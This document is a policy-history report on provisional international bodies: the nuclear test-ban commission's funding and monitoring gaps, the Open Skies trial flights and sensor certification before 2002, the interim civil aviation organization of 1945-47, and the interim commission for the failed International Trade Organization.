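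Pakistan voted for the treaty in 1996 but has refused to sign before India. The treaty assigns it a seismic station and an infrasound station for the monitoring network, and it has completed neither. Pakistan participates in the commission as an observer, so its diplomats can follow meetings but not vote. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the secretariat first met senior officials inside Pakistan in May 2018, and the officials affirmed their support for the treaty.

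Zerbo also encouraged India to become an observer, so that its scientists could work with the commission before their government decided about the treaty. India has not accepted. The commission admitted Cuba as an observer in 2015, and Cuba signed the treaty in 2021. But Cuba had no nuclear programme to protect, so its decision is a poor guide to what India might do.

North Korea has no stations on the treaty's list and no role in the commission. After it announced a halt to testing in April 2018, Zerbo urged it to sign and offered help. In June, after Trump's summit with Kim Jong Un in Singapore, the commission offered its verification services. By then North Korea had blown up tunnels at its test site in front of foreign journalists, with none of the commission's experts present to examine them. The surrounding stations can detect another test the size of North Korea's earlier ones, but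 they cannot show whether the remaining tunnels are usable.

### What the commission can do about arrears and silence

The commission's only formal penalty for unpaid dues is the loss of the vote. Members that fall behind lose it sooner than they would under the treaty, which would let States Parties be two full years behind. The penalty seldom matters, because members usually decide by consensus, but it mattered greatly when they had to choose an Executive Secretary in 2020.

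More than 70 countries were behind on their payments in July of that year, partly because of the pandemic. According to *CTBTO Clears Path for Leadership Decision* (Kimball, 2020), 29 of them asked to vote anyway because of exceptional circumstances. African states proposed to let all 29 vote, but the commission rejected this by 42 votes to 35, with 12 abstentions. Russia proposed to restore the vote to 15, including Iran and other states that had agreed on a payment plan. The United States strongly objected, apparently because of Iran. France, Germany and Switzerland supported the Russian proposal, which received 43 votes to 42, far short of the required two-thirds.

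The members finally adopted a shorter Canadian list, which included Afghanistan, Libya, Sudan and Yemen but not Iran, by 52 votes to 20. This left 123 states with a vote in the contest between Zerbo and Floyd, which Floyd later won. The penalty was meant to make governments pay, but it had led to a dispute over who would choose the head of the organization, and it mostly affected poor countries. The United States had lost its vote three times without losing access to any data.

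The commission has no comparable penalty for a station that stops sending data. It can send technicians, replace equipment, offer the operator a contract or appeal to the government. In 2025 the secretariat supported maintenance at more than 130 stations, and its visits included two Chinese radionuclide stations. These measures work when the problem is a broken detector or a missing spare part. If a government has ordered the operator to stop, the Executive Secretary can publicly report the missing data, as Zerbo did in 2019, but must then rely on political pressure.

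Arrears can eventually cause the same gaps in the data as a government switching off its station, if worn-out equipment is not replaced. Many stations are ageing, and the commission has postponed replacing major equipment. Its members gave up $12.4 million of an earlier budget surplus, most of it to keep the network running, but held the 2026 budget at the previous year's level. In a statement to the commission's budget group, the EU urged all signatories "without exception" to pay and worried that the frozen budget would limit the secretariat's plans.

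### Benefits without obligations

Supporters of this loose arrangement can point out that China eventually connected its stations, Russia completed all of its own, and the United States returned to the inspection work and paid for one of the most expensive stations. If the commission had excluded states that refused to ratify or withheld data, it would have lost its largest contributor and some of its most valuable locations. It would have saved almost no money, because sending existing data to one more government is cheap.

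Critics object that states get the benefits of monitoring without accepting its obligations. The Hudson Institute article calls on the commission to hold governments accountable for running their stations full time and to criticise Russia and China openly. The Nyonoksa case supports part of this argument. A host may cooperate for years and then stop when its data could embarrass it, which is when other governments need the data most. Average data availability figures hide this problem, since a week of missing data after an explosion matters more than months of routine outages.

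On balance, the arrangement has worked well for detection. Its overlapping stations have covered the known gaps for explosions of about a kiloton, and no member has been able to block the others' data by withholding its own. Harsher penalties would probably have produced less data, because the states most likely to be punished also host stations that would be hard to replace. The critics have a stronger case on very small explosions, because the only evidence may come from a single nearby station.

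Entry into force would not solve the funding problem. The United States is a State Party to the Chemical Weapons Convention and must pay its share of the OPCW's budget, but by October 2026 it had paid only 20 percent of the €17 million it owed for that year, according to Reuters' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. In November the OPCW was short a quarter of its annual budget, had used up its €8 million reserve, and planned to pause operational activities in December, including deployments to Syria.

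Once the treaty was in force, a government that switched off its station would be breaking a binding obligation, and other states could take the matter to the Executive Council. If they also had evidence of a possible nuclear explosion, they could request an inspection.

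## Open Skies trial flights before 2002

Between 1992 and the end of 2001, before the Treaty on Open Skies was in force, its signatories carried out nearly 400 trial flights over one another's territory. Their crews photographed real air bases, missile silos and naval ports, always with the host government's permission. In the practice inspections for the nuclear test ban, by contrast, experts look for a fictional explosion in an invented state.

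### Flights, quotas and sensors

The treaty lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take pictures. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such flights to the Soviet Union in 1955, but Soviet leaders suspected they were a cover for spying. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989 and, on Canadian advice, extended it to all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*, the US government hoped the flights would build confidence and make a military confrontation in Europe less likely. Unlike the two superpowers, most of the other states had no spy satellites.

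Twenty-five states signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. Kyrgyzstan signed that December, and the division of Czechoslovakia raised the number of signatories to 27.

Each state has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may carry out. The United States has a passive quota of 42, and Russia and Belarus share another 42. Germany's is 12 and Portugal's is two. Observers may fly anywhere except within ten kilometres of the border of a state outside the treaty. The host can restrict a flight for safety reasons, but not to protect military secrets.

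The treaty also limits image resolution to 30 centimetres for ordinary and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and three metres for radar. This lets an analyst tell a tank from a truck, but usually not one model of tank from another. Any member can buy a copy of the images from any flight.

The Soviet military feared that foreign aircraft would carry hidden sensors. In 1990 the Soviet Union agreed to open its whole territory, and in return the host gained the right to make visitors use one of the host's aircraft. Diplomats called this the "taxi option".

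### From Budapest to the Aleutian Islands

The first trial flight took place on 6 January 1990, the month before treaty negotiations opened in Ottawa. A Canadian military transport aircraft took off from Budapest and flew a large figure of eight over Hungary for three hours. The Christian Science Monitor's *`Open Skies' Inspection Takes Off* reported that it had no cameras or special radar on board, so the observers looked out of the window. The flight showed that a NATO country and a Warsaw Pact country could arrange such a visit quickly and safely. According to the Government of Canada (2010), Hungary made its return flight over Canada on 16 January 1992, in a Canadian aircraft.

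*Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the most detailed account of the later trials. It records about 350 missions among signatories from 1992 to 2001 and another 42 that involved states outside the treaty. Every signatory except Iceland and Kyrgyzstan took part. Germany participated in 38 percent of the flights, and Russia became much more active from 1996.

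| Date | Observers | Territory | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1993 | United States | Hungary | First American trial, with 12 other nations observing |
| June 1995 | Germany | United States | First foreign Open Skies aircraft over the country |
| October 1995 | Germany | Russia | Long route across Siberia |
| April 1997 | Ukraine | United States | First military aircraft from a former Warsaw Pact country over the United States |
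| July and August 1997 | Russia | United States and Canada | Two trials in succession |
| August 1997 | United States | Russia | American team landed at Kubinka, near Moscow |
| June 1999 | Russia | Germany | Flight over US bases during the build-up for Kosovo |
| July 2000 | Russia | United States | Route from Washington to Alaska and the Aleutian Islands |

In 1999 alone, states flew 64 missions, 39 percent of the number that the initial quotas would have allowed. Dunay and colleagues called the trials a "quasi-implementation" of the treaty. German crews inspected places that no other arms control agreement covered, such as sites beyond the Urals where Russia was destroying conventional weapons. Russia also let visitors fly over its intercontinental missile silos.

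Some trial flights involved Finland, Sweden, Slovenia, Croatia and the Baltic states, which were outside the treaty but possible future members. Several countries flew over Bosnia and Herzegovina to show how aircraft could help monitor a peace settlement. German crews photographed the flooding on the river Oder in 1997, and an American crew took more than 15,000 pictures in Central America after Hurricane Mitch in 1998. The flood and hurricane flights fit the treaty's preamble, which, in the text published by NTI, mentions a possible extension to environmental protection.

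### The host's consent

The treaty did not yet oblige any government to accept a flight, so the participants agreed on each trial bilaterally or in a small group. They followed most of the treaty's rules, except that they shared the images only among the states involved in the flight and the host could keep some airspace closed. Hungary and Romania could fly over each other under a separate Open Skies agreement, which they had concluded during the wider talks and which the United Nations circulated.

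The signatories provisionally applied only a small part of the multilateral treaty, including the provisions that set up the Open Skies Consultative Commission, a body of all the signatories that met in Vienna. This part also included two paragraphs on designating the people who would take part in flights, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article XIII*. It did not include the duty to accept flights. The Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992* gives 22 October 1993 as the date of provisional application, although the commission had started work on 2 April 1992, nine days after the signing. The signatories last extended provisional application in 2001.

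This division let governments settle technical questions together in Vienna without giving anyone a right to enter their airspace. The commission worked by consensus, so signatories could not impose a rule on one that objected.

### A Russian flight over the United States

In 1997 a Russian team flew over the United States in an Antonov An-30, a propeller aircraft built for aerial photography. It arrived at Dulles airport, near Washington, on 28 July and left a week later. Clear and Block (1999) described the usual procedure for such a trial in *The Treaty on Open Skies*, an official history by the US agency that ran the American flights.

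Planning started months before the flight. Officials from the two countries met to settle the dates, visas, hotels, fuel and payments. About four weeks ahead, they chose the route and the areas to photograph, with alternatives in case of bad weather. Under the treaty, the host would have only 72 hours' notice of a visit.

The trial then followed the treaty's timetable. The visitors sent a standard message at least 72 hours before arrival, giving their arrival time and their team members' names, and the hosts replied within a day. After landing, the visitors had 96 hours to complete the mission. They first received briefings on the weather, safety and local rules.

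American inspectors then examined the aircraft and its sensors to check that nothing had changed since the visitors described them. The inspection could last up to eight hours and had to end at least four hours before take-off. If the host doubted that a camera met the resolution limit, it could ask for a demonstration flight over a test target, and the visitors then had another 24 hours for the mission.

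The visitors handed over their mission plan, with the exact route and altitude, at least 24 hours before take-off. The hosts had four hours to accept it or propose changes, and the two teams had up to eight hours to reach agreement. If they failed, the treaty let the visitors cancel the flight but required them to tell all the other members why.

During the flight, escorts from the host country sat beside the visiting crew. The treaty allowed two flight monitors, an interpreter and one more monitor for each sensor station. The escorts checked that the aircraft kept to its route and that the operators used the cameras only as agreed. On a British trial flight over Scotland in 1996, an American observer initialled a record to confirm that he had watched the operator change the film. On 1 August 1997 the Russian camera photographed the naval station at Mayport, in Florida.

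After landing, the teams could develop the film in the host country (the Americans had a special laboratory for this in Ohio), or the visitors could take it home. If the visitors took it home, two people from the host country could travel with the film, watch the processing and return with a copy. Neither side therefore had to trust the other's account of what the camera had recorded. Only the two participants received the images from a trial flight, whereas every treaty member could ask for those from a treaty flight.

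### How to measure 30 centimetres

The Consultative Commission had to turn the treaty's limits into tests that governments with very different cameras would accept. It set up working groups on costs, sensors, notifications and flight rules, and adopted 24 decisions between 1992 and 2000. In autumn 1992 Danish, Russian and Canadian aircraft tested three different radars over special targets in Hungary, and the results helped the commission agree on procedures.

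The central question for cameras was what a resolution of "30 centimetres" meant. The treaty defined resolution as the smallest distance at which two objects still appear separate. The commission's Decision 3 made this measurable with a pattern of black bars on a white background. The resolution is the width of one bar in the narrowest group whose bars an analyst can still tell apart. Specialists in aerial photography usually count a black bar together with the white gap beside it, so the treaty's 30 centimetres are 60 centimetres by their definition. Many participants were disappointed to realise that the pictures would be less detailed than they had expected.

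A camera records finer detail when it is closer to the ground, so the commission did not need to ban sharp cameras. It only had to work out the minimum height at which each one may operate. The German team, for example, painted 19 pairs of bars on aluminium sheets. The widest bars measured 50 centimetres and the narrowest 6.25. An aircraft photographed the target at least five times, and analysts used this formula from Decision 3:

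H_min = (1/n) × Σ [H_i × (L_a / L_i) × (K_a / K_i)^0.45]

Here n is the number of photographs, and H_i is the aircraft's height when it took photograph i. L_i is the width of the narrowest bars that analysts can separate in that photograph, and L_a is the agreed limit of 30 centimetres. K_i is the measured contrast between black and white, and K_a is the agreed contrast of 0.4.

If an aircraft flies at 2,000 metres and analysts can separate bars 25 centimetres wide at the agreed contrast, the minimum height is 2,000 × 30/25, or 2,400 metres. If the measured contrast was 0.5, the bars were easier to see than at the agreed contrast, and the formula lowers the result to about 2,170 metres. In practice, the signatories accepted results between 25 and 35 centimetres, because weather and errors in measuring altitude also affect the outcome.

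Ten inspectors from different countries examined the negatives through a magnifier, and each judged which bars were visible. The team discarded the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the other eight, so a single inspector could hardly shift the result to favour or harm a particular country.

### Certifying the aircraft

Under the treaty, a state must have its aircraft and sensors certified before using them on quota flights. It invites the other members to the certification at least 60 days in advance, and up to 40 of their experts examine the aircraft and watch test flights over a target. The certification may last seven days.

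Germany held a full rehearsal at Cologne in June 1997. So many states wanted to attend that the organizers selected 40 observers from 20 countries and divided them between the aircraft, the target and the film laboratory. The crew tested 24 combinations of camera, film, filter and altitude, and all of them passed. Three months later, on a journey unrelated to Open Skies, the German aircraft collided with an American military transport off the coast of Namibia. All 33 people on the two planes died, and Germany decided not to replace its aircraft.

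In August 2001 Canada, Hungary, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought aircraft to a joint rehearsal at Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich. All the cameras met expectations, but the German and French targets gave minimum heights that differed by 20 percent because their bars had different spacing. That difference could have caused a dispute once a camera's certification had legal consequences.

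### What the signatories learned

The trial flights exposed problems that negotiators could not easily have foreseen. Pilots often had to fly below 1,000 metres to get under the clouds, but some cameras were too sharp to use at that height. Radar worked through cloud, but at a resolution of three metres its images showed so little that participants questioned whether it was worth the money. Ten countries shared one container of cameras that fitted under the wing of a transport aircraft. Crews could not replace the film or repair a camera in flight, and workers had to remove the container after every mission and store it in Brussels.

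A German trial flight over Frankfurt airport stopped all other traffic there for about an hour and a half, because Open Skies flights had priority. Dunay and colleagues thought nobody would repeat the flight. The trials helped to simplify certification, because states could submit minimum heights they had already worked out and inspectors only had to confirm them.

This preparation helped when the treaty took effect on 1 January 2002. Between April and July that year, inspectors certified aircraft and sensors for 16 members, and regular quota flights began on 1 August. In the first week of January 2002, Finland and Sweden, which had taken part in trials, applied to join.

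The US Air Force spent about $62 million on converting three aircraft and on related work, including a film laboratory. It then put one of the aircraft in reserve to save money. The American programme cost about $7 million a year from 1994 to 1997, according to Clear and Block.

Like the practice inspections for the test ban, the trials depended on willing hosts, so they could not show how a government would react to a flight it did not want.

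### Why ratification took until 2001

The treaty needed 20 ratifications to enter into force, including those of every state with a passive quota of eight or more. Twenty-two states had ratified by mid-1995, but Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, whose ratifications were required, had not.

In Ukraine, some officials worried about espionage and the cost of preparing airfields. Attempts to ratify the treaty failed in 1996 and 1998, partly because supporters had planned the votes poorly. Parliament approved it in March 2000.

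President Boris Yeltsin sent the treaty to the Russian parliament in September 1994. Many officers opposed it because they remembered American spy flights over the Soviet Union, but Dunay and colleagues considered the deadlock between Yeltsin and parliament a much bigger obstacle. The United States also cared more about getting Russia to ratify a treaty on nuclear missiles, so Moscow had little reason to hurry.

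Russia's parliament approved the treaty in spring 2001, more than a year after Yeltsin resigned. A note prepared for its members in February argued that Open Skies would give Russia more information about the United States and NATO at little cost. It estimated that the flights would add 6 to 7 percent to the information Russia collected, and suggested that Russia could earn money by leasing aircraft to other members. Russia's satellites were less capable than America's, so Russia had more to gain from aerial photographs. Belarus, which shared a quota with Russia, ratified at about the same time. Both deposited their ratification documents on 2 November 2001, and the treaty entered into force 60 days later.

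### The American and Russian withdrawals

The Congressional Research Service (2019) reported that by early October 2019 the treaty had 34 members, which had carried out 1,500 flights. Members had also begun to replace film with digital cameras after a Russian An-30 was certified for digital equipment in 2014, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017).

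During the trials, two governments that disagreed could leave each other out. Once the treaty was in force, members had to agree on the distribution of quotas by consensus, so a dispute between two of them could stop everyone's quota flights. BITS (2018), a research centre on transatlantic security, reported that this happened in 2018, when Georgia would not accept any distribution that included a Russian flight over its territory. Members agreed on a modified distribution only in October, for flights to resume in 2019.

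The United States withdrew from the treaty in November 2020, accusing Russia of breaking it by restricting flights over Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and near the Georgian border. Russia announced in January 2021 that it would leave too, according to the encyclopedia article *Treaty on Open Skies*. The Biden administration told Moscow in May that it would not rejoin, and Russia's withdrawal took effect that December. The remaining members kept the treaty but lost the right to fly over the United States and Russia, the two countries that had first made aerial observation seem necessary.

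## The provisional civil aviation organization, 1945 to 1947

The Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization (PICAO) set standards for civil flight. It was not a verification body, because it had no inspectors and never checked on the spot whether a government followed its advice. This report includes it because of its legal basis, a separate interim treaty that bound governments for almost 22 months before the permanent one entered into force. The two weapons commissions rested instead on resolutions of the signatory states, and the Open Skies signatories applied only a few clauses of their treaty early.

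### Two treaties from one conference

Before the Second World War, two conventions governed international flight. The Paris Convention of 1919 had 33 member states and the Havana Convention of 1928 had 11, according to *1944*, a history page from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO is the permanent successor to the provisional organization, PICAO. In November 1944, delegates from 52 nations met in Chicago to write a replacement for both conventions. The American invitation had already asked them to arrange provisional air routes and set up an interim council.

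The delegates completed the Convention on International Civil Aviation on 7 December. It needed 26 ratifications, half the number of nations at the conference, and ICAO records that the delegates expected these to take a long time. Meanwhile, governments had to convert a hugely expanded wartime air transport industry to peacetime use. The delegates therefore also wrote an Interim Agreement, which a government could accept simply by notifying the United States.

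The United States accepted the Interim Agreement on 8 February 1945. The U.S. Statutes at Large lists the agreement (*Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation*) among international agreements "other than treaties", which do not need the Senate's consent. The Convention did need that consent, and the United States did not deposit its ratification until 9 August 1946. Britain accepted the Interim Agreement in May 1945 and ratified the Convention in March 1947, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1953). The simpler procedure saved each country about a year and a half or more.

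| | Interim Agreement | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | On the 26th acceptance, 6 June 1945 | 30 days after the 26th ratification, 4 April 1947 |
| Duration | Three years at most | Unlimited |
| Members | Wartime allies and neutral states | The same, and others if four-fifths of the Assembly agreed |
| Council | Up to 21 states, elected for two years | 21 states, elected for three years |
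| Technical rules | Recommendations | Standards that a state must apply or declare its differences from |
| Disputes | Council arbitrated if all sides asked | Council decides if one side asks, subject to appeal |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | One year's notice, after the first three years |

Lawphil's copy of the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* describes PICAO as an organization "of a technical and advisory nature". The agreement nevertheless required its members to investigate accidents to foreign aircraft on their territory, recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and prosecute anyone who broke the local rules of the air. National authorities, rather than PICAO, carried out any inspections. They could search foreign aircraft on landing and inspect their papers. The agreement did not cover military, customs or police aircraft.

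The Interim Agreement left out an important right in the Convention, which allows foreign aircraft on non-scheduled flights to enter a member's airspace without asking first. These aircraft had no such general right until the Convention took effect.

A third Chicago treaty, the International Air Services Transit Agreement, let airlines flying scheduled routes cross the territory of other states that had accepted it. The treaty referred repeatedly to the Convention, which was not yet in force. Until it was, Article IV (in the text published by the Red Cross federation, IFRC 2020) treated most of those references as meaning the Interim Agreement, and references to ICAO as meaning PICAO, so nobody had to amend the treaty when the permanent organization took over.

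The three-year limit ran from the Interim Agreement's entry into force, so PICAO had to close by 6 June 1948, or sooner if another conference replaced it. If too few states had ratified the Convention by that date, governments would have had to negotiate a new arrangement or lose the organization.

### Setting up in Montreal

Canada, the host country, set up a preparatory committee about two weeks after the Interim Agreement took effect. According to ICAO's *1945*, the committee met 18 times before mid-August, with 25 staff on loan from the Canadian government. The committee drafted the budget, recruitment rules and agenda so that the Interim Council could begin work when it first met, in a Montreal hotel on 15 August 1945.

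The council elected Edward Warner, an American aviation official, as its president and appointed Albert Roper, the long-serving head of the Paris Convention's secretariat, as Secretary General. It also decided to stay in almost continuous session. ICAO's *1945-1946* reports that PICAO had 190 staff by the end of 1946. The chemical weapons secretariat had fewer just before its treaty took effect.

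All members belonged to the Interim Assembly, which met only once, from 21 May to 7 June 1946, with 44 member states present. The Assembly and the Interim Council both decided by majority vote, so a single government could not hold up a text, as it could in the chemical weapons commission.

### Standards issued as recommendations

The Chicago conference had left PICAO twelve draft annexes to the Convention, on subjects such as pilots' licences, air traffic control and maps. A thirteenth, on the operation of aircraft, was not ready in time, so PICAO had to write it. Specialists from the member states began meeting in technical divisions in autumn 1945 to revise the drafts. The Interim Council approved the results and sent them to governments as recommendations to adopt in their own regulations, as ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices* explains.

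Article XIII of the Interim Agreement obliged members to apply these recommendations "as rapidly as possible". This gave the recommendations some legal weight, but each government could judge for itself how quickly it could apply them. In 1946 the Assembly considered special agreements to make some of them fully binding, but decided that this would be premature. The New Zealand Delegation's *Interim Assembly Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization* (1946) reported "widespread evidence" that governments were already applying the recommendations as far as they could, though this was one delegation's impression and the report gave no figures.

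Members were much slower to send data. The agreement required them to have their airlines file traffic reports and financial statements, and PICAO sent out the forms in November 1945. By May 1946 it had received almost nothing. The New Zealand delegation attributed this to the disruption of air services during the war. The Assembly had no penalty to impose, so it asked governments to file what they could and to suggest improvements to the forms. Governments were more diligent about their duty to file their aviation contracts and agreements with the council.

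Some technical questions, such as which units of measurement to use, were also political. Many states had adopted the metric system, but most pilots and controllers used feet, and most aircraft instruments and maps were not metric. The Assembly noted that an immediate switch from feet to metres for altitude could be dangerous and left the matter to a special committee.

PICAO failed to produce an agreement on commercial rights, which would have determined which airlines could carry passengers on which routes. One of its committees worked on a draft for nine months. In early 1946 Britain and the United States made their own deal in Bermuda, which upset the emerging consensus. The United States would not accept an international body with mandatory powers over routes, and it insisted on broad rights for airlines to carry passengers between two foreign countries. The Assembly sent the subject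 back for another year of study.

### Regional meetings and the weather ships

In November 1945 the Interim Council divided the world into ten air navigation regions. At regional meetings, governments worked out which airports, radio aids and weather reports each region needed and which were missing. Four regions were urgent because armed forces were closing wartime facilities that civil airlines relied on. PICAO held its first regional meetings in Dublin and Paris in the spring of 1946. The Assembly praised the meetings but complained that governments had had too little time to prepare.

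The Dublin meeting in March 1946 dealt with the North Atlantic. Airlines needed weather observations from the open ocean, but no country had much reason to pay for them by itself. Britain and the United States had kept 20 weather ships there during the war. By September 1946 only four were left, Time reported.

The Assembly decided that interested states should pay for the weather ships, in money or in kind, instead of PICAO funding them from its general budget. Delegations from 13 states then met in London and worked out a complete scheme within eight days, according to The Spectator's *Ocean weather ships*. The agreement, signed on 25 September 1946, provided for 13 stations, where ships would observe the weather, relay messages and help in emergencies.

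ICAO's *The North Atlantic Ocean Stations Agreement* describes an early rescue at one of the ocean stations. In October 1947 a flying boat ran low on fuel between Ireland and Newfoundland. The pilot landed on the water near an American ship at the station, and the ship's crew saved everyone aboard the plane.

After PICAO ended, ICAO ran the scheme until 1975. ICAO's council unanimously took over PICAO's duties under the agreement, according to *International Civil Aviation Organization* (1948). States cut the number of stations to ten in 1949 and later to nine. Some parliaments had still not approved the 1946 agreement when the ships began work. The Belgian government introduced a bill to approve it in October 1950, more than a year after states had signed its replacement (Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp houdende goedkeuring van de volgende internationale akten* (1950)).

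### Ratification and handover

Only eight states had ratified the Convention when the Assembly met in May 1946. The United States wanted the others to ratify as soon as they could. But the Paris Convention still bound Britain, New Zealand and several European countries, and they worried that the new organization might start without them and fill its council. The Assembly asked all remaining states to deposit their ratifications together on 1 March 1947. Britain deposited its ratification that day. Spain deposited the 26th on 5 March, and the Convention entered into force on 4 April.

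The Assembly had also decided that PICAO's council, officers and staff would carry on under their existing rules until ICAO replaced them. The Interim Agreement already provided for the transfer of records and property, and PICAO's rubber stamps stayed in use with the letter P cut off. ICAO's first assembly opened on 6 May 1947, the day before the Interim Council's last meeting ended. At the end of the month the new council elected Warner as president and appointed Roper as Secretary General.

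ICAO credits PICAO with preparing ICAO's rules of procedure, organising its secretariat and choosing its two top officials. The continuity of people and records between the two organizations bears this out, although ICAO is praising its own predecessor.

### From recommendation to binding standard

PICAO's recommendations did not become binding when ICAO replaced PICAO. Under the Convention, two-thirds of the council had to adopt each annex, and the member states then had at least three months to reject it by majority. States also needed time to change their own laws. A 1948 parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand gives the dates for the first five annexes.

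| Annex | Origin | States had to apply it from |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Personnel licensing | Chicago draft E | 1 May 1949 |
| 2, Rules of the air | Chicago draft C | 1 January 1949 |
| 3, Meteorological codes | Chicago draft I | 1 January 1949 |
| 4, Aeronautical charts | Chicago draft J | 1 March 1949 |
| 5, Units of measurement | PICAO's study of measurement systems | 1 January 1949 |

A PICAO division finished its second round of work on the licensing rules in January 1947, but the ICAO council did not adopt them until April 1948, according to ICAO. They formally took effect that September, and states had until May 1949 to apply them. By 1953 ICAO had 15 annexes. Judging by their titles, ten of the twelve Chicago drafts had become annexes, one of them split in two, while the drafts on log books and airways systems had not.

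The first binding standards applied more than four years after the Chicago conference and 21 months after the Convention entered into force. Until then, governments worked with recommendations. Even afterwards, a state that could not comply with a standard only had to notify ICAO of the differences, though other states could then refuse entry to aircraft or crews whose certificates did not meet the standard.

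### Conditions that helped

PICAO closed 14 months before its deadline. The three-year limit may have discouraged delay, but it does not appear in the Assembly's resolution on ratification, and the common date in March 1947 had more to do with the Paris Convention. Such a limit also suits a treaty that any 26 states can bring into force. Under the same limit, the chemical weapons commission would have expired in early 1996, before enough states had ratified. The test ban commission would have closed in 1999, with most of its network unbuilt. Members could have agreed to extend either one.

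Commercial need probably mattered more. An airline cannot safely fly to a foreign airport that uses different radio procedures, so a government that ignored PICAO's recommendations mainly hurt its own airlines. PICAO's members cooperated less where they had little to gain, as with the statistics, or where they competed, as with routes. Commercial interest did not guarantee cooperation, since the trade organization that governments planned in the same years was never created.

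PICAO also inherited rules that most nations already used under the Paris Convention, and it had strong American support. The United States sent 64 of the 252 member-state delegates to the Assembly and later took on six of the ten weather stations in the 1949 agreement.

The Soviet Union did not join the provisional organization. It had refused to attend the Chicago conference, objecting to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, but the delegates reserved a council seat for it. In 1946 Britain, Australia, New Zealand and most European states wanted to keep the seat open, while the United States, Canada and the South American states wanted to fill it. The Assembly voted 20 to 18 to fill it, and then elected Ireland.

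The Soviet Union did not join the Convention until October 1970, according to ICAO, more than 23 years after PICAO closed. Airlines could follow common rules elsewhere without Soviet participation, but an arms inspectorate would have lacked access to one of the countries it most needed to inspect.

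## The interim trade commission whose treaty failed

Permanent organizations replaced the provisional bodies for civil aviation and chemical weapons, and the one for the nuclear test ban is still provisional because its treaty is not in force. The interim body for world trade continued after its treaty failed. Governments created the Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization in March 1948, and the United States gave up on the treaty less than three years later. The commission's staff stayed in Geneva until the 1990s, running a different agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). GATT never fully entered into force either, and its members applied it provisionally for 47 years.

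### An organization for world trade

During the Second World War, American and British officials planned an International Trade Organization (ITO) to keep governments from returning to the trade barriers of the 1930s. Toye writes in *The International Trade Organization* that such plans were based on the assumption that countries would lower their barriers only under common rules, because otherwise some would benefit from the others' cuts without making their own. Eighteen countries discussed a draft in London in 1946, 23 refined it in Geneva in 1947, and 56 met in Havana that November to finish it.

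The resulting Havana Charter of March 1948 covered employment, foreign investment, economic development, agreements to stabilise the prices of raw materials, and restrictive business practices such as cartels, as well as tariffs. The ITO would decide whether a country could use import quotas to protect a new industry. Governments could take disputes to the International Court of Justice, whose rulings would bind them.

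While drafting the Charter in Geneva, the 23 countries also negotiated tariff cuts with one another. They wrote the cuts into GATT, together with rules to stop governments from undoing them by other means, such as quotas. According to *More GATT Negotiating History* (2017), Eric Wyndham White, the UN official in charge of both sets of talks, left most of the work on GATT to his 29-year-old deputy, Julio Lacarte Muró.

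GATT was expected to be temporary. *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, a legal guide from the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced GATT in 1995, quotes a clause under which the corresponding parts of the Charter would replace GATT's main rules on the day the Charter entered into force.

### A commission with no end date

Fifty-two delegations at the United Nations Conference on Trade and Employment approved the *Resolution Establishing an Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization*. *International Trade Organization*, a note in the journal International Organization, reports that they included Argentina and Poland, which refused to sign the conference's Final Act containing the Charter. *Resolutions of the Conference*, a New Zealand government commentary, gives two reasons for creating the commission. Some questions needed more study than the delegates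 had time for in Havana, and advance preparation would speed up the ITO's first conference.

The commission had to convene that conference four to six months after the Charter received the last acceptance it needed. Until then it was to draft the agenda, the first year's budget, the financial and staff regulations and an agreement with the United Nations, and to study where the ITO should have its headquarters. It also had to produce the Chinese, Russian and Spanish texts of the Charter. It had no power over any government's trade policy.

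An Executive Committee of 18 members could exercise all the commission's functions, and Wyndham White became its Executive Secretary. Members paid no regular dues. The United Nations funded the commission with a loan, under rules that the United Nations Conference on Trade and Employment annexed to the resolution. If the loan was not enough, governments could lend more and deduct it from their future contributions to the ITO.

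Under the same rules, the commission would dissolve on the day the ITO appointed its first Director-General. The delegates set no other end date, whereas the provisional aviation organization could last three years at most. They evidently did not plan for the possibility that there would never be a Director-General.

The Executive Committee met in Havana and then, from 25 August to 15 September 1948, in Geneva, where it settled several questions of organization and procedure. By 1949 the commission had done as much of its main task as it could, according to the United Nations' *The International Trade Organization and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, a yearbook chapter covering 1959.

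### The Charter in Washington

The Charter was to enter into force 60 days after a majority of the signatories had accepted it. By April 1949, acceptance by twenty countries would have been enough, according to *International Trade Organization* (1949), a later note in the same journal. No country had a formal veto, so any twenty governments could have created the ITO without the United States. But few wanted an ITO without the world's largest economy. Australia ratified on the condition that the United States and Britain put the Charter into effect, and others waited for the United States to act.

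President Harry Truman submitted the Charter to Congress on 28 April 1949, more than a year after the Havana conference. By then its main supporters in the State Department had left the government. The economist William Diebold blamed the Charter's failure on an "unholy alliance" of protectionists and free traders, and Toye largely agrees. Protectionists thought the ITO would infringe American sovereignty. Groups such as the National Association of Manufacturers wanted freer trade, and even some kind of trade organization, but thought the Charter had too many exceptions.

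Many of these exceptions were needed to reach agreement in Havana. Most of the countries there considered themselves underdeveloped and wanted the freedom to protect new industries. The American negotiators therefore accepted that the ITO would automatically approve import quotas in certain cases, such as for industries founded between 1939 and 1948. American businesses had asked for rules to protect their investments abroad, and found the ones in the Charter too weak.

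In May 1948 Clair Wilcox, one of the American negotiators, told a private meeting of advisers that the Charter was "very one-sided". He said it would stop other countries from doing many things they wanted to do, while the United States would have to give up almost nothing. This may have been the administration's best argument, but using it publicly would have given other countries less reason to ratify.

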